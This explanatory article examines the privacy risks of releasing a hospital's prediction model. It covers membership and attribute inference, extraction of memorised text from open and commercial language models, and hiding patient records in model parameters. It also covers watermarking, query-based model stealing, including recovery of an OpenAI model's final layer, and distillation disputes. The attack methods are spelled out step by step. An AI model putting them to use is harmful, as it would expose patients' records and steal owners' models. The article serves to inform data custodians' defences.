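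Setting the threshold is also harder than it appeared in earlier tests. Researchers had often chosen it using the target's own scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models instead. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. About 91% of the records flagged as members were members when the prior probability of membership was 10%, and 67% when it was 1%, though the second figure varied widely between target models. Repeating the training with different random choices also considerably changed which records were flagged.

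A hospital that trains its network carefully is, on average, considerably safer than the early results suggest, though a few patients may still be highly exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez say that even a moderately reliable claim that a person was in the training data may give an attacker someone to investigate further.

### Tests on health records

GRAIMATTER, the project behind DARE UK's green paper, tested membership inference on models much closer to the hospital's. It ran 1,066,950 experiments on openly available tables of health records. The experiments covered seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines. For each kind, the team varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how deep a tree may grow. The team reported results only for models that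 predicted reasonably well, since nobody would want to release the others.

The team compared four attack scenarios. In the first, called the worst case, the attacker has the target's outputs for some known members and non-members and trains a classifier to separate them. This is unrealistic, because someone with the training data has no need to attack the model, but it shows how much the outputs can reveal about membership. The other three scenarios use a shadow model of the same type and with the same hyperparameters as the target, trained on a held-back part of the original dataset, a synthetic imitation of it, or an unrelated set of breast cancer records.

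The worst case gave the highest risk estimates on average and flagged many models that looked safe under the attack with held-back data. DARE UK argues that releasing such models would be dangerous even if current realistic attacks fail on them. This seems right for a model that a recipient can keep and attack again years later.

Older and simpler types of model were vulnerable too, including decision trees, random forests and support vector machines. With many random forest settings, the attack's AUC was 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another. A custodian therefore can't approve a model just because the same settings were safe on another dataset.

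Some settings were risky on every dataset tested, though, and the project's draft rules suggest which to avoid. For a random forest, they require at least five training records at each end point of a tree, because an end point with only one patient records that patient's outcome. They also require each tree to use a random resample of the patients. Without resampling, every tree is fitted to every patient, so all the trees may reproduce the same person's unusual features.

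The team then trained a model to predict from a random forest's hyperparameters whether the forest would be vulnerable. When trained on one hospital dataset and tested on another, the model was right in 88% or 89% of cases, after weighting. This is slightly at odds with the finding that risk often fails to carry over between datasets, but the two analyses defined vulnerability differently, and this one compared only two hospital datasets. A developer could use such predictions as an early warning, but they can't replace a test of the finished model.

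### Inferring a missing fact

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a person's record uses the model to infer the rest. In another of DARE UK's invented examples, researchers release a model that predicts cancer risk, trained on 200 patients. One is an MP who is publicly known to be 62, diabetic, asthmatic and a smoker. The attacker wants his weight category, which has four possible values, and his blood pressure category, which has five. She queries the model with his record completed in each of the 20 possible ways. The model is 93.8% confident for overweight with slightly high blood pressure, and no more than 57.7% confident for any other combination. She correctly concludes that the MP is overweight and has slightly high blood pressure.

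This may only be good prediction, however. If most diabetic smokers in their sixties are overweight, any accurate model will help an attacker guess that the MP is overweight, even if he has never been a patient at the hospital. Published research on smoking and lung cancer lets people make similar guesses about any smoker, and nobody considers that a breach of the study participants' confidentiality.

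Comparing models trained with and without a person's record shows whether an attack's success depends on that record. Suppose the hospital trains several networks with a patient's record and several without it, then runs the same attack on all of them. If the attack finds her true blood pressure category 70% of the time in both groups, it is relying on a general pattern rather than her record. If it succeeds 90% of the time with her record and 40% without it, her record accounts for the extra 50 percentage points. For the MP, one combination stands out so sharply from similar ones that memorisation is the likelier explanation, but only this comparison could confirm it.

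Retraining the model for every patient would take a lot of computation, so GRAIMATTER instead ran the attack on two groups of records, those used in training and those held back. Its Attribute Risk Ratio is the success rate on the first group divided by the success rate on the second. A ratio of 1 or less suggests the model reflects general patterns, while a higher ratio suggests it has retained something specific to its training records. For a random forest trained on records of deaths in hospital, the ratio was above 1 for some attributes, including high blood pressure, and below 1 for others, including one type of heart disease. The number and depth of the trees strongly affected the risk.

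The ratio is 2 whether the attack succeeds on 2% of training records and 1% of others or on 80% and 40%, though the second leak is much more serious. Because the ratio is an average over patients, it could also hide one badly exposed person, whom a comparison with and without her record would reveal.

A guess based on general patterns can still do harm. An insurer could use the hospital's network to guess that a customer has heart failure and charge her more, whether or not she was ever a patient there. Leaving her record out of the training data would not prevent this, so the hospital has to restrict how the recipient uses the model.

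### What does having the parameters add?

*ML Privacy Meter* (Murakonda and Shokri, 2020) notes that parameters also carry information about particular training records, so white-box access could in principle reveal more than predictions alone. So far the gain for membership inference has been small. Jebreel and Sánchez describe it as marginal at best, because the loss is the strongest single sign of membership, and anyone who knows the true outcome can calculate the loss from a precise probability.

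This matters when choosing between releasing a model and offering it as a query service. LiRA needs one query to the target model for each row of a table, and the attacker does most of the computation on their own machine. A limit of 100 queries a day would seriously slow down a company that wanted to screen a million residents, but it would not stop the company from checking one patient. To protect her, the hospital would have to change what the service returns, for example by giving a yes or no instead of a probability. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that see only such labels can identify members with few false positives.

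### Large language models

Language models are a separate case because developers train them on enormous collections of text and often use each text only once. Training hundreds of shadow models to imitate a large language model is also expensive, so most attacks have used none and relied on signs such as an unusually low loss. Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for these attacks, but much of this apparent success came from badly designed tests.

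The best-known example is WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023, so a model trained in between could have used only the first group. But the two groups also differ in subject and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier that looked only at the words, with no access to a language model, and identified 94.7% of the members with 5% false positives. That was far better than the best published attack, so a high score on WikiMIA doesn't show that a model has leaked anything.

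Other test sets had the same flaw. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight datasets for language and image models, and on every one a method that did not use the model beat the best existing attack.

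Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the models saved during training. They took a copy saved partway through training and labelled the texts it had already been trained on as members and the texts still to come as non-members. The developers had shuffled the texts before training, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had been trained on them. Classifiers given only the text did no better than chance, as expected. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5, which is chance level.

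Those attacks used little compute, so they may have failed because they were weak, not because the models leak little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models to run LiRA, a stronger attack, on targets with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts it ranked as the most likely members were in the training data. Half of all the texts tested were members. If only 1% had been, a text with the same evidence of membership would have had about a 2% chance of being a member.

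Training on the same data more than once made the attack stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. For another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Texts used late in training and longer texts also tended to be easier to detect. With the amount of data fixed, larger models were more vulnerable, but when the data grew along with the model there was no steady trend, so the risk for today's much larger models is hard to predict.

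Suppose the hospital took an existing language model and trained it further on its 10,000 discharge summaries. The summaries would probably be more exposed than these results for general web text suggest, because the dataset is small and developers often make several passes over it. An attacker could also realistically repeat the extra training many times from the same public model, which would make LiRA practical again.

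The meaning of membership is also less clear for text. DARE UK notes that under the current definition, changing one pixel of an image makes it a non-member, even though it still shows the same patient. A discharge summary with one word changed would also count as a non-member, as would a colleague's letter repeating most of it. The attacker probably cares only whether the model was trained on something about the patient, and a test for exact copies could miss that.

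## Can training records be recovered from a released model?

A recipient can sometimes recover training records exactly, including records they have never seen. Membership inference only tests whether a record they already have was used in training. Recovery is easy if the model file stores the records, and possible if a generative model has memorised them or somebody has hidden them in the parameters. An ordinary network that returns a single probability reveals much less.

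### Models that store their training records

Anyone who opens the file of a k-nearest-neighbours model can read the patient records stored in it. A support vector machine stores only the records that affect its predictions. With the two outcomes coded as +1 and −1, it predicts the sign of

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where xᵢ is a stored patient's record, yᵢ is her outcome, αᵢ is a weight, K measures how similar she is to the new patient x, and b is a constant. Training sets αᵢ to zero for patients who are easy to classify, and the model drops them. The patients who remain, called support vectors, lie near the boundary between the two outcomes or on the wrong side of it. If the outcomes are hard to separate, the file may contain most of the training data.

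In a case study that DARE UK built on a public anonymised dataset, researchers train a support vector machine inside a trusted research environment (TRE) to predict whether patients admitted to hospital will survive. The model predicts very well, and the researchers ask to export it. Staff find exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records in the file, and the researchers reply that the model won't work without them. DARE UK suggests either switching to a method that stores no records or is protected by differential privacy, or keeping the model on a secure web service. The web service helps only if users can't read the stored records through queries, and Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, knew of no way to prevent users from doing so.

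The researchers' reply isn't true of every support vector machine. If K multiplies each of one patient's inputs by the other patient's corresponding input and adds up the products, the sum reduces to one weight per input. The developer can then export those weights and delete the patients' records. Standard software may still save the support vectors in the file, in which case someone has to remove them.

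Real TREs have had similar near misses. Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, used synthetic data to recreate cases from PIONEER, a TRE in Birmingham, in which staff had stopped patient records from leaving. In one case, a researcher asked to export a model's performance figures, but the Python tool that saved them had also saved the training table. In another, the file contained a support vector machine that stored patient data, nested in a dictionary inside a list. The researchers had converted each value to its distance from the mean in standard deviations, but they had also asked to export the means and standard deviations, which would have allowed the original values to be recovered. For example, if the mean age is 60 and the standard deviation is 12, a stored value of 1.5 corresponds to an age of 78.

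Staff sometimes looked more closely at unusually large files, but that support vector machine took up only a few kilobytes. The type of model isn't a reliable guide either. Ritchie and colleagues show a saved file for a simple linear regression that contains all four observations used to fit it. A custodian therefore has to check the file's contents, even for a model that doesn't need its training records.

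### Model inversion

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart described an attack on face-recognition models that needs no stored records. The attacker chooses a person's name and starts with a blank image. She works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence in that name, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. In symbols, each step is

x ← x + η ∇ₓ f_c(x)

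where x is the image, f_c(x) is the model's confidence in the name c, ∇ₓ is the direction in which the confidence rises fastest, and η is the step size. Training adjusts the parameters to suit the data, while this attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. It is easiest with the parameters in hand, but an attacker can also estimate the direction from many queries.

Song and colleagues explain that the result is an input typical of the chosen class, and with faces this can be a recognisable person. The same attack would reveal very little of the hospital's data. In a logistic regression, the weights always give the direction of steepest increase, so the search raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one until each reaches its limit. It might end with a 100-year-old who has had 40 earlier admissions, whether or not such a patient exists.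 A neural network would give a less crude result, but that result would reflect thousands of readmitted patients, whose individual differences mostly cancel out.

Inversion works on face-recognition models because each class is one person. Photographs of the same person differ in lighting and expression but share facial features, so even an average of them looks like that person. A hospital model that recognised patients by voice would have the same weakness. A diagnostic model might also have it if one of its categories was a rare disease that only one training patient had, especially if the model had overfitted to that patient's record.

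Other inputs may produce equally high confidence while looking like noise. Later attacks therefore use a second model, trained on public faces, to restrict the search to realistic images. But this makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the detail comes from the public faces. An attacker could end up with a convincing but inaccurate portrait of the person.

Ritchie and colleagues use "model inversion" for a different attack, in which the attacker searches for a training dataset that would have produced the model's parameters. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients does little to narrow this search, because countless sets of 10,000 patients would produce practically the same coefficients. A network with 10 million parameters rules out many more datasets, but the search is also far harder.

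### What generative models memorise

A generative model can reproduce a memorised record directly, because it outputs the same kind of material it was trained on. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To test for memorisation, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it continues with exactly the remaining 50.

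Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a single attempt shows little about how often a passage will come out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of the whole continuation,

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

where each q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after all the text before it. Even if every q is 0.9, p is only about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. Nobody has to make the 1,000 attempts, since running the passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

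A model might also produce the right 50 tokens by chance, so Cooper and colleagues tested models on books published after the models were trained. In one novel from 2025, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below 10⁻¹³%. They also tested Phi 4, a model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. Passages above the threshold are therefore very likely memorised, though the model may have learned them from a copy elsewhere.

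Researchers tested 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection the books came from, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

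About 43% of the Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The Harry Potter figure was 4.4% for an older Llama model of nearly the same size, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

As with membership inference, an average can hide the worst cases. If the hospital trained a language model on 10,000 discharge summaries and found that 0.6% of passages were extractable, those passages could be one sentence from each of many summaries or the complete summaries of 60 patients. Counting only exact matches also underestimates the risk. Cooper and colleagues report that passages near the 0.1% threshold often come out almost word for word on the first try, and an almost exact copy of a patient's summary would be just as harmful.

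A hosted model can leak text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measured how much of the first Harry Potter book came out of four commercial models from early 2025, counting unbroken blocks of nearly identical text. The longest block was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words in total, or 4% of the book. The hospital therefore can't assume that a query service would keep memorised summaries private, although it could watch for suspicious requests and block them.

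Researchers have extracted images in a similar way. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 500 pictures from each of 350,000 captions that appeared often in its training data. They looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture, and confirmed about a hundred copies of training images.

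Famous books and popular images are probably easier to extract than patient records because they appear many times in the training data. A discharge summary usually appears once, though training on a small set of summaries several times could have a similar effect. The attacker also needs the start of the summary, but hospitals often use templates, so someone who knows a patient's name and date of birth might be able to write it. Templates also complicate the test, because a model may predict a standard phrase about follow-up appointments without having memorised any patient's record. The hospital could allow for this by comparing the probabilities that its model and the public model it started from give to the same passages.

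A model's size also limits how much it can memorise. John Morris and others estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and measured how much the models retained. At that rate, the hospital's 10-million-parameter network could hold 4.5 megabytes, or 450 bytes per patient. It would probably memorise less, because learning general patterns also uses capacity. A network trained on tables may also have a different limit.

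The readmission network also cannot output what it has memorised, because it returns only a probability. An attacker who wants complete records from it would have a better chance if someone hid them in the network during training.

### Records hidden on purpose

Song and colleagues consider a data holder who trains a model with someone else's code. The code runs in a sealed environment, so its author can't see the data or the training. Only the trained model leaves the environment, and it has to predict well. The researchers found three ways to hide training records in the model's parameters, and a fourth that an attacker can exploit using only queries to the model.

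The simplest way to hide records in a model is to overwrite the low-order bits, the final binary digits of each parameter. Computers often store a parameter as 32 bits, and changing the last 16 alters its value by less than 1%. In the hospital's network, 10 million parameters with 16 spare bits each provide 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes. The records of all 10,000 patients, at 1 kilobyte each, would fill half of that space. The file stays the same size, so checking its size would not reveal them.

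Song and colleagues encrypted training data, which makes the hidden bits look random, and overwrote 18 to 22 bits of each model parameter with it. Accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points. From one text classifier, they recovered the equivalent of 70% of the training data without errors.

The second method changes the training itself. The code adds a term to the loss,

C = −λ |corr(θ, s)|

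where θ is the list of parameters, s is an equally long list of secret values, corr is their correlation, and λ controls how strongly the term counts. As training reduces the total loss, it also pushes the parameters into line with the secrets. The attacker later rescales the parameters to get approximate values back. When Song and colleagues hid photographs in a network that classified faces by gender, the recovered pixels were off by an average of 15 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the network lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy.

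The third method hides one bit in the sign of each parameter, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The training code penalises parameters with the wrong sign. The method stored 25 photographs in the gender classifier, compared with 200 for the correlation method, but the average pixel error was just 0.15 and accuracy didn't fall.

In the query method, the code generates extra inputs, gives them labels that encode the secret, and adds them to the training data. The attacker knows how the code generates these inputs, so she can recreate them, submit them to the finished model and read the secret from the labels it returns. With 170,000 generated images, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces from a classifier that output only "male" or "female".

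This would be slow against the hospital's query service. A 1-kilobyte record takes about 8,000 yes-or-no answers, or 80 days at 100 queries a day. The number of invented inputs is also limited, because the network must still perform its intended task. One of the face classifiers still worked with 5.8 invented inputs for every real one. At that ratio, the hospital's 10,000 patients would allow 58,000 invented inputs, enough for about seven records.

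Later work has found other uses for the spare capacity in models. *EvilModel* (2021), by Zhi Wang and others, hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier while reducing its accuracy by less than one point. Attackers can also put a backdoor in a pretrained model so that it captures records from later training. Hiding data can take much less skill. Baragilly and colleagues point out that Python code can store any table of numbers in a model object's existing properties, where it looks like part of the model.

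### Is a dishonest researcher a realistic threat?

Ritchie and colleagues consider the risk of an insider hiding data in ordinary statistical outputs negligible. Researchers in a trusted research environment can already see the records, so hiding a few values in a table to get them out involves a lot of effort and risk for little reward. They know of no evidence that anyone has done it.

Ritchie and colleagues think there is a real threat of researchers using models to smuggle out training data, because models often use images, genomes and other data that are valuable only as complete records. A researcher can't reproduce a whole scan from memory but could hide it in a model, and staff at trusted research environments (TREs) have no established way to check for this. Ritchie and colleagues still expect attacks by outsiders with black-box access to be more common.

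Their argument is about motive and opportunity, so the lack of known cases doesn't count heavily against it. The argument also applies to the hospital's tables. A researcher could memorise a few patients' details, but not 10,000 records. The researcher may also be honest but using a library that someone else has tampered with, which is closer to the situation Song and colleagues describe.

*Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes records that leak because a model is overtrained from records that a malicious researcher embeds in it. Tests for the first problem can easily miss the second. Hiding records in the low-order bits of a network's weights hardly changes its predictions, so a membership inference test based on those predictions would give almost the same result with or without 10,000 hidden records.

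### Countermeasures against hidden data

The hospital can erase the parameters' low-order bits by rounding, or replace them with random noise, as Song and colleagues suggest. It can also compare the model with a copy saved automatically at the end of training. DARE UK's prototype software for TREs does this, and in one example it detected that a researcher had trained a model with unsafe settings and then edited the file to show safe ones. Or staff can review the training code, run it themselves and release the resulting model.

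| Where the records are hidden | Room in the hospital's network | Rounding to 16 bits | Comparison with the saved copy | Staff retraining from reviewed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 20 megabytes | Erases them | Reveals changes made after training | Removes them, unless the code itself writes them |
| Correlated parameters | 10 million approximate values | Little effect | Reveals nothing | Works only if reviewers spot the added term |
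| Signs | 1.25 megabytes | No effect | Reveals nothing | Works only if reviewers spot the added term |
| Extra labelled inputs | About 7 kilobytes | Little effect | Reveals nothing | Works only if reviewers spot the invented inputs |

An attacker who expects rounding can hide data in higher bits. Every model that Song and colleagues tested could spare at least 18 bits per parameter, so erasing 16 would still leave the attacker two, or 250 bytes per patient in the hospital's network. The hospital should therefore round off as many bits as it can before accuracy starts to suffer.

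Reviewing the code is difficult because the added terms look like regularisation, a standard way to reduce overfitting, and the invented inputs look like data augmentation, the routine practice of adding altered copies of training examples. If reviewers miss these additions, retraining will hide the records in the model again. Staff also need to review the libraries the code uses and read the code as plain text. Baragilly and colleagues inserted 100 synthetic patient records into a Python notebook, and the records were invisible when the notebook was opened in the usual way.

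Retraining can produce slightly different parameters each time, even when nobody has tampered with the model, so staff can't reliably check a researcher's model by comparing it with their own. They have to release their own copy, which means the model is trained twice. That would take little compute for the readmission network but a lot for a large language model.

Staff can also check the distribution of the parameters, but they need to know what it would look like in an honestly trained model. Song and colleagues found that the correlation method visibly distorted the distribution, and that hiding data in the signs pulled more parameters towards zero. But ordinary regularisation can also pull parameters towards zero, and adding extra inputs left no visible trace.

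A smaller model is a more dependable safeguard because it has less room to store training data, whichever method is used. When Song and colleagues reduced the size of a face classifier, it predicted about as well but memorised far less of the hidden data. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients has only 80 bytes of parameters, too few to hold even a tenth of one patient's 1-kilobyte record. If it predicts readmission nearly as well as the network, the hospital has good reason to release it instead, after checking that the file contains nothing else.

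## How can an outside party copy a model?

A company that receives the hospital's model file can copy it like any other file. Code running on the hospital's machine might copy the parameters into its results. A company that can only send queries has to rebuild the model from the answers. That takes 21 queries for a small logistic regression, but nobody has publicly shown how to do it for a complete commercial language model. The company may not need an exact copy, though, because it can train its own model to give similar answers.

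### Proving that someone copied a released model

The hospital's licence can forbid the company to pass the model on, but the hospital must still notice a breach and prove it. Similar predictions from a rival product are weak evidence of a breach, because two honest developers with similar patients would build similar models. Owners therefore look for similarities that are very unlikely to arise by chance.

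An owner can make copies of a model easier to identify by putting a watermark in its parameters, as Yusuke Uchida and colleagues proposed in 2017. During training, an added loss term, similar to those that can hide patient records in a model, makes the parameters encode a secret message. To check a suspect model, the owner multiplies its parameters by a secret table of numbers and reads one bit from the sign of each result. An unrelated model would match a 64-bit message about once in 18 quintillion tries. The check requires the suspect model's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to hand over without a court order.

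Yossi Adi and colleagues described a watermark in 2018 that an owner can check by querying a model. The hospital could invent 100 unusual patient records, toss a coin to label each one "readmitted" or "not readmitted", and train the network to return those labels. An independent model would match about 50 of them, and its chance of matching 90 or more is below one in 10¹⁶. The hospital must deposit the records and labels with a third party before it queries the rival's model, because otherwise it could copy the labels from that model's outputs.

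A fingerprint uses behaviour the model already has, so the owner can make one after release. The owner looks for inputs on which the model gives unusual answers, often near the boundary between two outcomes, and tests whether the suspected copy gives the same answers. The owner also has to test these inputs on independently trained models to estimate how often a model that isn't a copy would match. The accuracy of the estimated false-accusation rate therefore depends on how good that set of comparison models is.

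Those tiny probabilities of a chance match also assume that everyone is honest. A thief can try to remove the watermark by training the model further, deleting some of its connections or distilling it into a new model. In 2022, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested published watermarks for image classifiers against many such attacks and found that none was robust in practice. Jian Liu and colleagues later showed that a dishonest accuser can construct inputs on which independent models make the same mistakes, and so appear to prove a theft that never happened. A watermark with verifiably random labels is strong evidence of copying if it is still present, but its absence doesn't show that the suspect is innocent.

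### Solving for the parameters

Copying through queries is easiest for a logistic regression. With 20 inputs, the probability p of readmission satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights and b is a constant called the intercept. The company chooses the inputs and the service returns p, so only the 20 weights and the intercept are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation in these 21 unknowns, and 21 equations are enough to solve for them if none follows from the others.

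The simplest approach is to set every input to zero first. If the service returns 0.10, the intercept is log(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. The company then changes only the number of earlier admissions, from zero to one. If the probability rises to 0.20, the log-odds rise to −1.39, so the weight on earlier admissions is 0.81. Nineteen more queries give the other weights. Rejecting queries about impossible patients, such as those aged zero, would not prevent the attack, because queries about 21 sufficiently different real patients would also work.

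Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average, and the copies' probabilities were within a billionth of the originals'. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on how many patients the hospital used for training. Even with a limit of 100 queries a day, an outside party could copy the 20-input regression on the first day.

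An attacker can copy a decision tree without solving equations, because each end point of the tree often returns a distinctive confidence value. The attacker can use that value to recognise the end point, then vary one input at a time to find where the answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues copied their own credit-scoring tree from BigML, a commercial service, in 1,150 queries.

The obvious defence is to return less information, for example by rounding the probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack that copied regression models with several outcomes. Rounding to two places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than attacks that used only labels.

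If the model answers only yes or no, each answer shows only which side of a boundary a patient is on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. She takes one patient who gets a yes and one who gets a no, tries a patient halfway between them, and repeats this on whichever half contains the change in answer. She needs 20 queries to locate a single point on the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of attack took about 50 times as many queries as solving equations. At that ratio, copying the hospital's regression would take roughly 1,000 queries, or 10 to 11 days at 100 a day.

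The copy would also be incomplete, because the company would get the hospital's decisions without its probabilities. Doubling every weight and the intercept leaves all the yes-or-no answers unchanged when the cut-off is 50%, so the labels determine the weights only relative to one another.

### Neural networks as linear pieces

A version of the same attack is possible against many neural networks because they are built from linear pieces. Their units use a rule called ReLU, which passes on a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As one input increases, the network's raw output follows a straight line until some unit's sum crosses zero. The line bends at that point, and the bend reveals information about that unit's weights.

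Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, build on an attack from 2020 that uses these bends. The attacker finds a record x exactly at a bend caused by a unit in the first layer. She moves a small distance ε either way along input j and computes

[f(x + εeⱼ) + f(x − εeⱼ) − 2f(x)] / ε = g|aⱼ|

where f is the raw output, eⱼ is a change of one in input j alone, aⱼ is the unit's weight on that input, and g is the same for every input. On a straight stretch the result would be zero.

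Repeating this for every input gives the relative sizes of the unit's weights. Changing two inputs together shows whether their weights have the same sign, and another test shows which side of the bend the unit is active on. The attacker doesn't need to know the factor g, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. Once she has the whole first layer, she can calculate its outputs and use the same method on the second layer.

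Earlier attacks required the attacker to know the number of layers and units. Shen and colleagues first guess that a layer has one unit, then raise the guess by one at a time. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra unit. They copied a range of deep networks this way, so keeping the architecture secret now protects a model less than it did before.

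Progress has been slower when the service returns only labels. In 2025 Nicholas Carlini and others published a label-only attack whose required computation was supposed to grow only polynomially with the network's size. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units are almost always active, and that finding an input that switches one off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They proposed using information from other layers to avoid this problem.

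The same researchers have since copied complete trained networks from labels alone, which they believe is a first for deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found a way to work out the units' active sides from data the attacker has already collected. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves this step. The copied networks classified small images of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, though these inputs were random numbers, not real images.

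The hospital's network is still well beyond what these demonstrations copied. A network with such narrow layers has about 14,000 parameters if it reads a standard 784-pixel image, compared with the hospital's 10 million. The label-only attack also requires a fully connected ReLU network, high-precision arithmetic and the freedom to submit any numbers as input. Many fields in a patient record are categories or whole numbers, so a service that accepted only valid values for them would block the tiny input changes the attacker relies on.

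### The last layer of a language model

Language models are even harder to copy, because they take tokens as inputs and contain components that these methods can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues started from the output instead and recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models.

The final layer converts h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

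z = W g(prompt)

Here z is the list of scores, g(prompt) is the list of internal numbers, and W is an l × h table of weights. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, and h may be only a few thousand when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If h were 2, the attacker could normally work out the scores for any third prompt by combining those for the first two. She collects scores for random prompts until she can calculate each new list from the old ones. The number of independent lists is h, and a standard factorisation of them gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h table.

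OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bonus from the results.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the hidden dimension, h, of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both values. They estimated that extracting the full final layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response.

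Nobody can run a language model with only its last layer. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning the last one. Their result matters mainly because the weak point was an ordinary developer convenience that apparently neither company had recognised as a way to read parameters.

### Imitating a model without its parameters

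Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy's fidelity (whether it matches the original's answer on every input) from its accuracy (whether it does the task as well as the original does). Most competitors would be satisfied with accuracy, which they can get by training another model on the original's outputs. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

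Suppose a company sends 50,000 of its customers' patient records to a hospital's network in the normal course of business, and the network returns each patient's probability of being readmitted. The company saves each record with its probability and trains its own network to reproduce those probabilities. A probability is often more useful for this than the real outcome, because 0.35 is the hospital network's estimate of the patient's risk, while "not readmitted" is compatible with almost any risk. The company doesn't need to know the network's architecture or send unusual inputs, so the hospital would have trouble distinguishing it from an honest customer.

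An outside party can closely imitate a model even if it sees only the labels the model predicts. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 label-only queries to imitate small neural networks, and the imitations agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test cases. An imitation of the hospital's model would probably match the original least closely for unusual patients, who seldom appear among the queries. A watermark in the original's parameters would not carry over, because the new network has its own parameters.

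### The distillation disputes

A language model's answers are especially useful for distillation because they can include the worked reasoning that another developer wants its model to learn. In 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model, OpenAI accused the Chinese company of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). During the peer review of their *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers replied that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages, which include text written by AI.

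OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese firms using third-party routers to get round access restrictions. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

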